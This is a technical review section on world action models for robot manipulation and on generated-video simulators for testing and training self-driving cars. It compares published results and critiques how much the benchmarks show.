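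The company tested policies on a task in which the ALOHA robot passes a cube from one arm to the other. It ran every checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on hardware, with half of each set using cube positions outside the training range. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, and they failed in similar places. This is a large test by the standards of the field, but it covers one task with a rigid object. With 100 hardware trials per checkpoint, two success rates must differ by about 14 percentage points to be distinguished reliably, so the test can confirm the simulation's ranking only where the gaps are wide.

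### Real data, physics and gains on hardware

| Method | Real data for a new task | Source of the physics | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated demonstrations (Jang and colleagues) | 10 to 25 recordings, or only photographs if the robot has thousands of recordings of other tasks | Video model, with no check | Gains of 9 to 25 points on known tasks; 11.2% to 43.2% on new behaviours |
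| Generated motion, simulated contact (Xie and colleagues) | 3D models of the objects | Physics engine | 84% on known objects, 80% on new ones, no baseline |
| Practice in a video model (Sharma and colleagues) | A photograph and an instruction, after training on a large collection of robot recordings | Video model, whose errors the policy can exploit | 28.5% to 67.5% over four tasks |
| Reconstruction (World Labs) | Recordings of the scene, objects and demonstrations | Simulation checked against the real robot | An hour unattended on five tasks, no success rates |

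The gains in the last column can't be compared with one another because the robots, tasks and starting policies differ. Practice in a video model has the best evidence of improvement, since Sharma and colleagues compared it with the alternatives on the same arm. Their tasks were simple, though, and a robot can handle a drawer or an aubergine with a loose grip. It can't plug in a cable that way, so for that task there is a stronger case for training in a simulation that engineers have checked against the real cable.

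Some developers are already trying to make such simulations cheaper to build. MicroAGI, which trains a YAM arm to swap Ethernet cables, uses AI agents to create and calibrate them, according to Docca. If that works across many tasks, the main cost of reconstruction will fall, and video models will have to simulate contact accurately, as well as be convenient, to compete.

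## Using a video model to control a robot

When a robot practises in a generated world, a video model generates the video and a separate policy chooses the robot's actions. A world action model (WAM) does both in one network, usually a video generator trained further on robot recordings. Its developers hope it will need fewer recordings than a vision-language-action model (VLA), whose backbone learned from still images and text.

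The training signal also differs. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA learns only from the actions in a recording, while a WAM also learns from the observations that followed them. For half a second of recording, a VLA has a short list of joint positions to match, while a WAM has the same list plus several whole images.

### Pictures, and the motion between them

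Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe one of the best-documented WAMs, a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model called DreamZero, which appeared in February. Let o be the camera frames so far, c the instruction and q the robot's joint positions. Let o⁺ be the frames of the next 1.6 seconds and a⁺ the actions over the same period. DreamZero learns the joint probability of frames and actions, which factorises as

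p(o⁺, a⁺ | o, c, q) = p(o⁺ | o, c, q) · p(a⁺ | o, o⁺, q)

The factor for o⁺ is video prediction, and the factor for a⁺ is an inverse dynamics model.

This is the product rule of probability with one added assumption. The last factor leaves out the instruction c, which assumes that the instruction adds no information once the future frames are known. That is reasonable for "pick up the blue cup", because a video of the gripper closing on the blue cup already shows which cup to pick up. It is less reasonable for "hold it gently", because a gentle grip and a firm one can look the same.

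The factorisation suggests why a WAM might handle tasks that nobody recorded on the robot. Video prediction can draw on what the generator learned from the internet. Inverse dynamics has to be learned from robot data, but it is much the same for every task, because the same joint movements carry a gripper 10 centimetres to the left whether it is reaching for a cup or a shoelace.

Some WAMs use a separate network for each factor. DreamZero uses a single network to remove noise from the video latents and the actions together, because Ye and colleagues expected this to keep the actions and video better aligned. Both designs include an action in their output. A model that only predicts the result of a given action, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, needs a program to search through candidate actions.

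### One turn of the control loop

On the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, DreamZero's program works as follows.

1. An autoencoder compresses the current camera views, tiled into one picture, into latents. The transformer processes them and stores the results in its KV cache, which holds up to 6.6 seconds of video.
2. The program draws random noise for two latent frames of video and for 48 actions. The transformer removes the noise from both at once.
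3. A filter smooths the 48 actions, and the robot begins to carry them out at 30 a second.
4. The cameras record what actually happens. The program encodes the real frames and joint positions, adds them to the cache and throws the predicted frames away.
5. The program returns to step 2 while the robot is still carrying out the earlier actions.

Step 4 limits drift because every prediction starts from real images, so errors can grow for at most 1.6 seconds. It does not correct mistakes within those 1.6 seconds. If the predicted video shows the gripper closing beside the cup, the real gripper will do the same, and only the next prediction can correct it.

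Step 5 lets the robot keep moving while the network computes. The network must finish before the 48 actions run out, and sooner is better because the robot acts on old images until then. For example, a cup sliding at half a metre a second travels 7.5 centimetres in 150 milliseconds.

At first, DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce each set of actions on one GPU, using 16 denoising steps. The team cut this to 150 milliseconds, or about seven predictions a second, on two of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. Each denoising step needs two passes through the network, one with the instruction and one without, so the team ran the two passes on separate chips. When the predicted velocity barely changed between steps, the program reused it, so only about four of the 16 steps were computed in full. These changes, along with compiled code and lower-precision numbers, account for the drop to roughly 350 milliseconds,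 a 16.6-fold speed-up.

The rest of the 38-fold speed-up came from a variant called DreamZero-Flash, which uses a single denoising step. Its training pairs very noisy video with actions at every noise level, so the network learns to produce clean actions while the predicted video is still mostly noise. On a table-clearing task, the robot completed 83% of the work with four steps, 52% with one ordinary step and 74% with one Flash step. Ten attempts per version are too few to tell whether the nine-point drop from four steps to one Flash step is real, so this test doesn't confirm Ye and colleagues' claim that the whole speed-up causes no loss in performance.

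### DreamZero on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers recorded about 500 hours of people operating the AgiBot by remote control in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. They sought variety, so the average recording lasts more than four minutes and contains about 42 small tasks. They trained a separate model for a second robot, the single-armed Franka, on the public DROID dataset.

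The DreamZero paper compares its model with two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. One version of each VLA started from its vision-language backbone and learned only from the same robot recordings as DreamZero. The other started from the published policy, which had already trained on thousands of hours of data from many robots, and then learned from the same recordings. All tests took place in new surroundings with new objects. The scores measure task progress, so unfinished tasks can earn partial credit.

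| Test | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA | VLAs without earlier robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 tasks present in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near 0% |
| AgiBot, 10 new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |
| Franka, 20 tasks with new verbs | 49% | 33% | Not tested |

The more than twofold gain was on the AgiBot. Its new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. DreamZero scored 85.7% on the hat task. The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some credit. On the Franka, the gap was smaller and full successes were rare. DreamZero completed 9 of 40 attempts, GR00T N1.6 completed 5 and π0.5 completed 3.

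The advantage also narrowed after the researchers trained every model further on 12 to 40 hours of recordings of a single job. DreamZero was clearly better than the pretrained VLAs at packing fruit, but only about as good at folding shirts and clearing tables.

Most of DreamZero's failures began when the model predicted the wrong events in its video and the arm accurately followed that prediction. This is useful to developers because they can find the mistake by watching the predicted video, and a better video generator should directly improve the policy.

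Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn a task from video without action labels. They filmed people doing nine of the new tasks eight times each (12 minutes of video), and a different two-armed robot, the YAM, doing the same (20 minutes). They then trained DreamZero a little further, using only the video-prediction part of the loss for these clips. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human videos and to 55.4% with the robot videos. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so each gain is only a little larger than its uncertainty, and this promising result needs a larger test.

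In another experiment, the team adapted the AgiBot model to the YAM using 55 recordings totaling about 30 minutes. The YAM could then follow instructions involving objects that were not in those recordings, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. The two robots have similar grippers, which must have helped.

### Cosmos 3 and the two meanings of 28.1%

NVIDIA turned Cosmos 3 Nano, the 16-billion-parameter version, into a policy by training it further on DROID's 350 hours of recordings. The policy receives three camera views and the arm's joint positions. It outputs the next 32 joint positions, about two seconds of movement, along with the matching video latents. During control, the program doesn't decode the latents into pixels, because moving the arm requires only the joint positions.

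The main test was RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks with ten attempts at each. Every task has a vague, an ordinary and a specific wording. The figures are success rates.

| Policy | Kind | Vague | Ordinary | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano, with the action-data stage | WAM | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, without that stage | WAM | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
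| DreamZero | WAM | 14.9% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 5.4% | 7.2% | 5.3% |

In NVIDIA's comparison of a WAM with a VLA, Cosmos 3 scored 39.7% and π0.5 scored 28.1% when given specific instructions. In a separate comparison with ordinary instructions, the full Cosmos 3 policy scored 36.8%, and a version without the stage that added action data from people, cars and robots also scored 28.1%.

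The two policies have the same architecture, so the 8.7-point rise from 28.1% to 36.8% reflects the extra training stage, as the technical report says. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, a blog post for developers, wrongly cites the rise as clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture.

Without that stage, the WAM scored almost exactly the same as π0.5. π0.5 had already trained on recordings from many robots, so video pretraining seems to have made up for the WAM's lack of this experience without giving it a lead. The full version of the WAM was clearly ahead, especially on complex tasks with ordinary wording, where it succeeded in 25.3% of attempts and π0.5 in 13.5%. With vague wording, no policy succeeded on more than about 7% of the complex tasks.

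On RoboArena, people with the same type of robot arm compare pairs of policies on real tasks without knowing which is which. The Cosmos 3 policy ranked first there on 30 May 2026. The action-data stage also sped up learning on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks with a robot set-up new to the model. After 500 training steps, the version with that stage succeeded in 24.6% of attempts and the version without it in none. After 2,000 steps, the success rates were 97.4% and 95.2%, so the benefit on this small, familiar kind of task was mostly faster early learning.

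### GR00T 2

NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a WAM built on Cosmos, on 9 November 2026. Its predecessor from April, GR00T N1.7, was still a VLA (NVIDIA, 2026).

In the main test, robots attempted 50 tasks that the target robot had not performed in training. Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 at least once without demonstrations of the task. With one demonstration of each task, the average success rate was 71%, and with five it was 95%.

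The count of 40 tasks is separate from the average success rate without demonstrations, which is also 40, but in percent, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu. Completing a task at least once is a weak requirement, since a policy that succeeds in 15% of attempts has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The success rates with demonstrations are more informative. Five demonstrations take less than three minutes of robot time, and the further training takes about half an hour on one consumer graphics card.

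The pretraining data consist of about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers, and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. The robot data make up about 5% of the total hours.

GR00T 2 can also learn a skill from demonstrations given with a different body. In one experiment, a robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of attempts, after learning the task only from human demonstrations. In another, a YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. The model still needed some general movement data from the target robot first, to learn how that robot's joints behave.

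### Does the robot have to generate the future?

Most of a WAM's computing time goes into video that nobody watches. Whether the robot needs that video is the main dispute about these models. Write v for the future video. A policy that generates the future before acting rests on the identity

p(a | o, c) = ∫ p(v | o, c) · p(a | o, c, v) dv

A program can generate one future video and then choose actions to match it, or a network can learn the policy directly, without generating video. With perfect networks and unlimited data, both methods would give the same policy. Researchers disagree about what real networks learn from a limited number of robot recordings.

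Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tested this in March. They started from the 5-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan2.2 and attached a smaller network of 1 billion parameters for actions. In training, the video network learns to predict future frames and the action network learns to predict actions, and the loss is a weighted sum of both errors:

L = L_action + λ · L_video

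The researchers blocked attention from the action tokens to the future frames, so the action network could use only the video network's encoding of the current image. To control the robot, the program runs the video network once on that image, without generating future frames. The researchers built three variants from the same parts and compared them on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of more than 50 two-armed tasks, with 100 attempts per task.

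| Variant | Video prediction in training | Future generated during control | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes, together with the actions | 90.6% |
| Video first | Yes | Yes, before the actions | 91.3% |
| No video objective | No | No | 83.8% |

Generating future video at decision time made no meaningful difference to performance, but removing video prediction from training lowered it by 8 points. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per decision on one consumer graphics card, less than a quarter of the time taken by WAMs that generate future video. Yuan and colleagues concluded that predicting video mainly helps a network learn good internal representations, and that the robot doesn't need the predictions themselves.

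However, the policies trained on 27,500 demonstrations of the same tasks used in the test. The team's real-world test also used towel folding for both training and testing, with 60 hours of recordings as the training data.

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in November on tasks absent from the training data. They used the same video generator and an action network of the same size. One policy generated the future first and the other used the Fast-WAM design.

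| Test | Fast-WAM design | Future generated first |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar simulated tasks | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO, with changed objects, positions, wording or tasks | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| DROID, three new tasks in simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID, three new tasks on a real arm | 13.3% | 80.0% |

On familiar tasks the two designs are again almost equal. On the new DROID tasks the Fast-WAM design did much worse than the policy that generated the future, folding a towel in 10% of attempts compared with 70%. When asked to put three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM design placed at least one in 80% of attempts but never placed all three. It also handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the target after missing a grasp.

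The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. A network can learn the right actions for a task from robot recordings of it, without generated video. For a task that nobody recorded, the knowledge of what should happen is in the video generator. Generating video of the future seems to be a reliable way to use that knowledge, but a policy that uses only the encoding of the current image apparently fails to do so.

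The size of the gap still calls for some caution. Kapoor and colleagues trained both policies themselves, their DROID results cover six tasks, and the difference on LIBERO-PRO was only 7 points, or 3 when they trained the video and action networks in separate stages. The gap was 87 points in another simulation, so its size probably depends on details of the training as well as on the principle.

### Cheaper substitutes for a generated future

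A rough prediction of the future may be enough, since DreamZero-Flash kept most of its performance when its predicted video had gone through only one denoising step. Kapoor and colleagues built their model, iWAM, on the idea that the policy only needs information about which of several possible futures it is heading for.

A flow-matching generator turns each pattern of noise into one particular video, and the process can also run backwards. For each demonstration, the researchers take the recorded future, run the process backwards to find the noise that would have produced it, and pass that noise through the video network once. The action network learns from the intermediate values of that pass. An ordinary generator's first step contains only the initial direction of travel, so they also train the video network to predict the average velocity over the whole journey:

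z_s = z_t + (s − t) · v(z_t, t → s)

Here z_t is the latent video at noise level t, and v is the average velocity between levels t and s. During control, the program draws fresh noise, which in effect picks one future. It then runs the video network once on that noise, without producing the video. In simulation on DROID, iWAM came close to the success rate of full generation with about one sixth of the delay.

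*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) instead proposes a model that predicts a short sequence of latent actions, the compressed codes for changes between frames that Genie 1 and DreamDojo infer from unlabelled video. These give the action network an explicit plan of how the task should progress, and predicting them takes much less computation than predicting images.

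*W2A* (2026) goes furthest in reducing the computation needed for each decision. Fast-WAM still runs the video network once per decision, whereas W2A uses a video model only as a teacher, in two stages of distillation, the second of which trains an action model from scratch. The robot then runs only the action model, and the video model stays in the data centre. The paper reports that knowledge useful for choosing actions transfers to the action model and improves it. Given iWAM's results, tests on tasks absent from the robot's training data will matter most, because a student can easily match its teacher on familiar tasks.

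*Language-Forcing* (2026), on humanoid robots, uses the same attention rule as Fast-WAM, so the program can drop the future frames during control. It adds a language-based training signal. A frozen vision-language model generates descriptions, and training aligns the network's internal features for future frames with them. This step is also skipped during control.

### Against VLAs with the same robot data

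Comparisons of world action models (WAMs) and vision-language-action models (VLAs) on equal robot data support a more modest claim than "VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models". Others used that phrase to sum up a talk by Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA. Researchers can train both policies on the same robot recordings, but they can't give them the same pretraining, because a WAM's backbone has trained on video and a VLA's on images and text. The comparisons are therefore between two kinds of pretraining.

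The WAM's advantage was largest in Ye and colleagues' AgiBot tests, where VLAs without earlier robot data made almost no progress when trained on the same 500 hours. In a smaller comparison on easy pick-and-place tasks, the VLA scored 0% both at its original size and when enlarged to match DreamZero, often hovering near an object without touching it. This shows that a VLA can fail on varied recordings that a WAM learns from, but a baseline that scores zero on easy tasks is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned one would do.

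The RoboLab results are less favourable to DreamZero. All the policies tested had trained further on DROID, and π0.5 beat DreamZero at every level of instruction detail, by 4 percentage points with specific instructions. DreamZero had led π0.5 by 15 points in its developers' own test on real Franka arms, but that was a difference of six successes in 40 attempts.

On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM scored 91.8%, while two other WAMs without robot-data pretraining scored 77.3% and 80.6%, about the same as the VLA π0.5 at 79.8%. The differences among WAMs are as large as the difference between the average WAM and a good VLA.

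The cleanest evidence that video prediction helps during training comes from a variant of Fast-WAM trained without the video objective but otherwise unchanged. It kept the video-pretrained backbone but scored 8 points lower.

Developers still build VLAs. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot itself and adapts to a new body with a few hours of data.

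General-purpose models also compete with video models for controlling robots. In an NVIDIA study from October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through an agent framework, completed 74.8% of RoboLab's tasks, according to Huxiu, about twice the success rate of the Cosmos 3 policy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Neither is a specialised robot model. Success in these benchmarks evidently depends largely on working out what to do next, which a strong reasoning model can do without a video generator. But Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds for each decision, which is workable in a simulation that waits for it but too slow for a real robot that has to react to moving objects.

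### What improves with scale

A WAM can be scaled up by enlarging the network, the robot data or the video data. To test network size, Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero models of 5 and 14 billion parameters on easy pick-and-place tasks. The larger model made 50% progress and the smaller one 21%. The smaller model more often made nonsensical predictions, which the arm then acted on. The difference is large, but two sizes are too few to show how performance scales, and Ye and colleagues say that WAMs still lack scaling laws like those known for language models. Fast-WAM's 91.8% with 6 billion parameters suggests that size matters less when the tasks are familiar.

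Varied robot data worked better than repetitive data. A DreamZero model trained on 500 hours of varied recordings made 50% progress on the easy tasks, while one trained on 500 hours of repeated recordings of 70 tasks made 33%. Inverse dynamics would explain this, because the model has to learn which commands go with which changes in the picture, and more recordings of the same movement add little.

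The clearest sign of a trend is that performance improves with more human video. As NVIDIA increased the amount in GR00T 2's training, average progress over 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%, according to Huxiu. NVIDIA had reported in April that more human video also predictably improved GR00T N1.7, a VLA trained on more than 20,000 hours of it, so this result does not by itself favour WAMs. WAMs can use such footage more easily, though, because they can learn from the frames even when nobody has recorded the actions.

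### Size, force and long tasks

DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to make seven predictions a second, while current VLAs make more than 20 a second on consumer GPUs. Smaller models are closing this gap. A 4-billion-parameter version of the Cosmos 3 policy runs on Jetson Thor, a computer small enough for a robot to carry, and produces 32 actions per pass, enough to control the robot at 15 commands a second. GR00T 2 Turbo, a light version for humanoids, takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on the same computer, and a faster controller turns its output into whole-body movement.

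The best way to speed up a WAM depends on its design. *WAMJET* (2026) points out that even WAMs that share a backbone can differ in their slowest stage, which may be image encoding, denoising, action generation or the transfer of data between them. DreamZero would gain little from leaving out the video, because its actions pass through the same 14 billion parameters at every step. Fast-WAM gains a lot from leaving it out, because it runs its large network once and repeats only the small one.

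This approach has trouble with force because cameras do not record it. An inverse dynamics model that works from frames alone often can't tell a light grip from a firm one, even with better video. The robot's joint readings supply part of the missing information. Ye and colleagues chose the name "world action model" over "video action model" partly because later versions could predict touch and force as well as images. *Physical Canvas* does predict touch, but so far it has been used as a practice environment for other policies.

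It is unclear how well WAMs handle precise tasks. Ye and colleagues expect DreamZero to struggle with tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key, because its varied training data contain few repetitions of any such movement. They also cite work from the same year in which a WAM did well at tasks with millimetre tolerances, so the difficulty may come more from their data than from WAMs in general.

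Short memory is a problem in long tasks. DreamZero's cache covers 6.6 seconds, so a robot that put the coffee in the cupboard ten seconds ago has no record of it. Success rates also multiply across steps, so a task with ten steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds in only about 60% of attempts.

To address GR00T 2's shortcomings, NVIDIA puts a reasoning model above it that plans the steps, checks the result of each, and calls other tools when a part falls or a step fails. In a test, a robot tried to assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each. It succeeded 97 or 98 times per toy with the reasoning model and 71 to 84 times with GR00T 2 alone. Another NVIDIA project, RoboTTT, instead lengthens the policy's own memory. Docca reports that RoboTTT handles a context a thousand times longer than earlier leading policies did, without taking longer per decision.

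## Simulating traffic for self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have long had video paired with actions, which robot makers lack. A car's cameras record video whenever it is on the road, and its sensors log the steering and speed for every frame. The actions are simple, since speed and the curvature of the path describe most of what a driver does. A car that drives well also touches only the road, so its world model doesn't have to predict the delicate contact that makes grasping hard to simulate. As early as 2016, George Hotz of comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, co-wrote a paper on learning a driving simulator.

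The recordings contain very few accidents. In the US, a crash occurs about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. At those rates, a car hits a tree about once every 840 million miles, over four times the distance that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered without a human driver by February 2026. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, says a fatal accident occurs about once every 100 million miles, the distance 1,000 trucks drive in a year.

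### Where a recorded drive stops being useful

The simplest way to test new driving software is to feed it recorded camera images and compare its choices with the human driver's. This kind of replay assumes that the other traffic moves as it did in the recording, whatever the tested car does. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl, 2021) named this assumption. The assumption can be good enough for training, since their policy ranked first on the leaderboard of CARLA, a conventional driving simulator.

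Replaying a recorded drive fails as a test once the software chooses differently from the driver. Suppose the recorded car kept going at 50 km/h and the software brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds the tested car is 6 metres behind the recorded one, but the next image still shows the road from the recorded car's position. A van that was following the recorded car never had to slow down, so in the replay it drives through the tested car. Replay also hides steering errors, because software that drifts towards the kerb keeps receiving images from the middle of the lane.

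A closed-loop simulator therefore has to draw the view from wherever the tested car has gone, and move the other road users in response. The method that takes the least computation is to project the recorded image into the new camera position using estimated depth. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) found that this works only within about 4 metres of the recorded path and gets night-time lighting wrong. Gaussian splats fitted to the recording, which NVIDIA sells as NuRec, also deteriorate away from the path. A video generator can fill in what no camera recorded, but some of it will be invented.

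### The Waymo World Model

Waymo (2026) announced its generator, the Waymo World Model, in February. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, which had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to output lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. Waymo's cars use both sensors, so a simulator without lidar would test only part of their software.

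Engineers can change how the car drives in a scene, for instance to test whether it could safely have kept going where it had yielded. They can also move other road users, switch the traffic lights or change the road layout. Typed instructions change the weather and the time of day, or create an entirely new scene. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there, and a variant that needs less computation handles longer scenes, such as negotiating a narrow lane.

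Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. They show the model's range, but its output is hard to check because Waymo picked events that its fleet almost never records. For example, Waymo will have few real lidar readings of an elephant to compare with the generated ones.

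On validation, Waymo says only that simulating such events creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark". Its announcement gives no error figures and does not compare simulated drives with real ones. The billions of virtual miles Waymo mentions cover all of its simulation, so they are not evidence of this model's accuracy.

### Wayve's GAIA models

Wayve, a British company, has published much more about how its models work. *GAIA-1* (2023) compressed video into discrete codes and predicted the next code, as a language model predicts the next word. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with 8.4 billion parameters that uses flow matching and generates up to five camera views together. The model receives other road users as 3D boxes with a position, size and direction. The researchers hid some of these details at random during training, so an engineer can leave out a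 car's direction and the model will fill in a plausible one.

The car's own speed and curvature enter every layer through a scale and shift, which made the video follow the actions more accurately than cross-attention did. Curvature needs special handling because useful values run from 0.0001 to 0.1 per metre. GAIA-2 rescales each value y with

symlog(y) = sign(y) · log(1 + s·|y|) / log(1 + s·|y_max|)

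where s is 1,000 for curvature. A motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre has a curvature of 0.001, only 1% of the maximum, but the formula turns it into 0.15. A bend with a radius of 100 metres becomes 0.52. Gentle bends, which make up most driving, therefore don't vanish next to hairpins.

Wayve launched GAIA-3, with 15 billion parameters, in December 2025 to evaluate its driving software. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports the company's claim that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results in early studies, but gives no figures for the match.

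### A driving policy trained inside a world model

comma.ai has published measurements from real roads. Goff and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter world model on 400,000 one-minute clips of driving, about 6,700 hours. The model receives two seconds of past video and the car's new position, and then predicts the next image.

The model also receives one second of the recording from several seconds later. That clip shows where the human driver ended up, so the model can plan a path back when the simulated car has drifted off course. The driving policy learns to copy this path. The policy never receives the later clip, so it has to learn to recover from its mistakes using only the images so far.

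A policy can also learn to exploit flaws in its simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom players did. With projected images, the distortions grow with the distance from the recorded path, so the policy could read the required correction from the distortions instead of from the road. The researchers countered this by adding noise to the numbers that the policy extracts from each image, which limits what they can carry to roughly 700 bits. Each number carries at most

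½ · log₂(1 + SNR)

bits, where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. At a ratio of 3 that is one bit, too little for fine detail about distortions to get through alongside the lane and the car ahead.

| | Trained on recordings only | Trained with projected images | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles into its lane, simulated | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change, simulated | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
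| Error on recorded drives | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of distance engaged, real roads | No figure | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy trained only on recordings had the lowest error on recorded drives but failed most of the driving tests, which ran in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator. This is strong evidence against judging a driving policy by its error on recorded drives.

The case for the world model over plain projection is weaker, since the two did equally well in simulation. When the researchers commanded a half-metre sideways shift, the generated video showed a smaller one, so a policy trained on that video gets images that understate how far it has strayed.

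The last row comes from about 87,000 trips by 500 users of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, over about two months. The policies only steered, while a conventional controller set the speed. Engagement measures how willing drivers were to leave the system on. It doesn't count dangerous mistakes, and the two sets of trips may have covered different roads. Still, the trips show that a policy trained in a generated world can steer real cars well enough for people to keep using it.

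### OmniDreams and AlpaGym

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates the camera images for a conventional driving simulator. A driving policy proposes a path, and AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, moves the car and keeps track of where everything is. AlpaSim's state is turned into a rough drawing of lane lines and boxes, from which OmniDreams generates the next camera frames. The Programmable World Model similarly used ordinary code to keep track of the state of the world. NVIDIA built the 2-billion-parameter model from Cosmos and trained it on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries.

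One GB300 chip produces 68 frames a second for a single camera, but four cameras require 16 chips to reach 105 frames a second. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video at 30 frames a second, and AlpaSim commits the car to its planned path for that long. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres in that time. Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving policy, normally replans ten times a second, so a test of emergency braking in this set-up would make its reactions look slower than they are.

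Generated video also still drifts, becoming less like real footage as a drive goes on. NVIDIA measured this with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower when they are more alike. Over 20-second drives, the distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

To check OmniDreams as a test environment, NVIDIA ran four policies through 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams supplying the images and once with NuRec. Both gave the same ranking by number of incidents, and NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. The test doesn't establish this, because NuRec is itself a simulator. The count also included only incidents within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec is reliable and a generator is least needed. Three of the four policies were the same model with four, two or one cameras,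 which are easy to rank. Further from the path, NuRec's images deteriorated sharply and OmniDreams' much less, but that comparison measures realism, not whether a policy fails in the same situations as it would on the road.

NVIDIA also turned OmniDreams into a driving policy, a world action model for cars. It collided in 4.2% of simulated drives, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, a model five times larger. Most of the difference was in rear collisions, which occurred in 3.0% of drives compared with 5.3% for Alpamayo. Front collision rates were similar, at 0.9% and 1.0%. Some rear collisions may result from replaying recorded traffic, if a simulated car keeps to its recorded path and runs into a car that has braked.

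AlpaGym, which NVIDIA launched alongside OmniDreams, trains driving policies in AlpaSim by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA suggests starting with this reward:

R = progress − 10 · collision − 5 · off-road − 0.01 · distance from the recorded path

The last term pulls the car back towards the region where the pictures are most reliable. This recipe uses NuRec's reconstructed scenes, not OmniDreams' generated ones, and NVIDIA's instructions include no before-and-after results. The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* notes that NVIDIA gave no reliable comparison with outside systems such as Waymo's or Tesla's. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios than a leading baseline after practice in generated scenes.

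### From generated traffic to the road

Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA do not appear to have published results comparing how the same driving policies perform in generated video and on real roads. Google DeepMind has made this kind of comparison for robot arms. The survey *World Models* treats it as an open question whether photorealistic generation improves a car's planning or only supplies extra training data.

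*World Engine* (2026), which generates the traffic and reconstructs the images, comes closest to providing a measured link. It runs a driving policy on recorded drives to find scenes where the policy would crash or leave the road, then rebuilds those scenes as Gaussian splats. A diffusion model generates new movements for the other road users, such as a sharper cut-in. The policy then trains on the resulting scenes by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The first test used 288 difficult scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset, each simulated for four seconds.

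| Further training on | Scenes without a crash or leaving the road | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Recordings of rare events | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare events | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Simulation that responds to the car | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The same, with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Training on replays made the policy much safer, but apparently by making it overly cautious. Training with generated traffic made it slightly safer still, while maintaining its progress along its route. However, the tests ran in the same simulator as the training, which favours the full system.

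The developers then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which is installed in more than a million vehicles and had trained on over 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% over 643 test cases, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the new policy needed no human intervention. The old policy needed one intervention, after it tried to accelerate while another car was merging in front of it.

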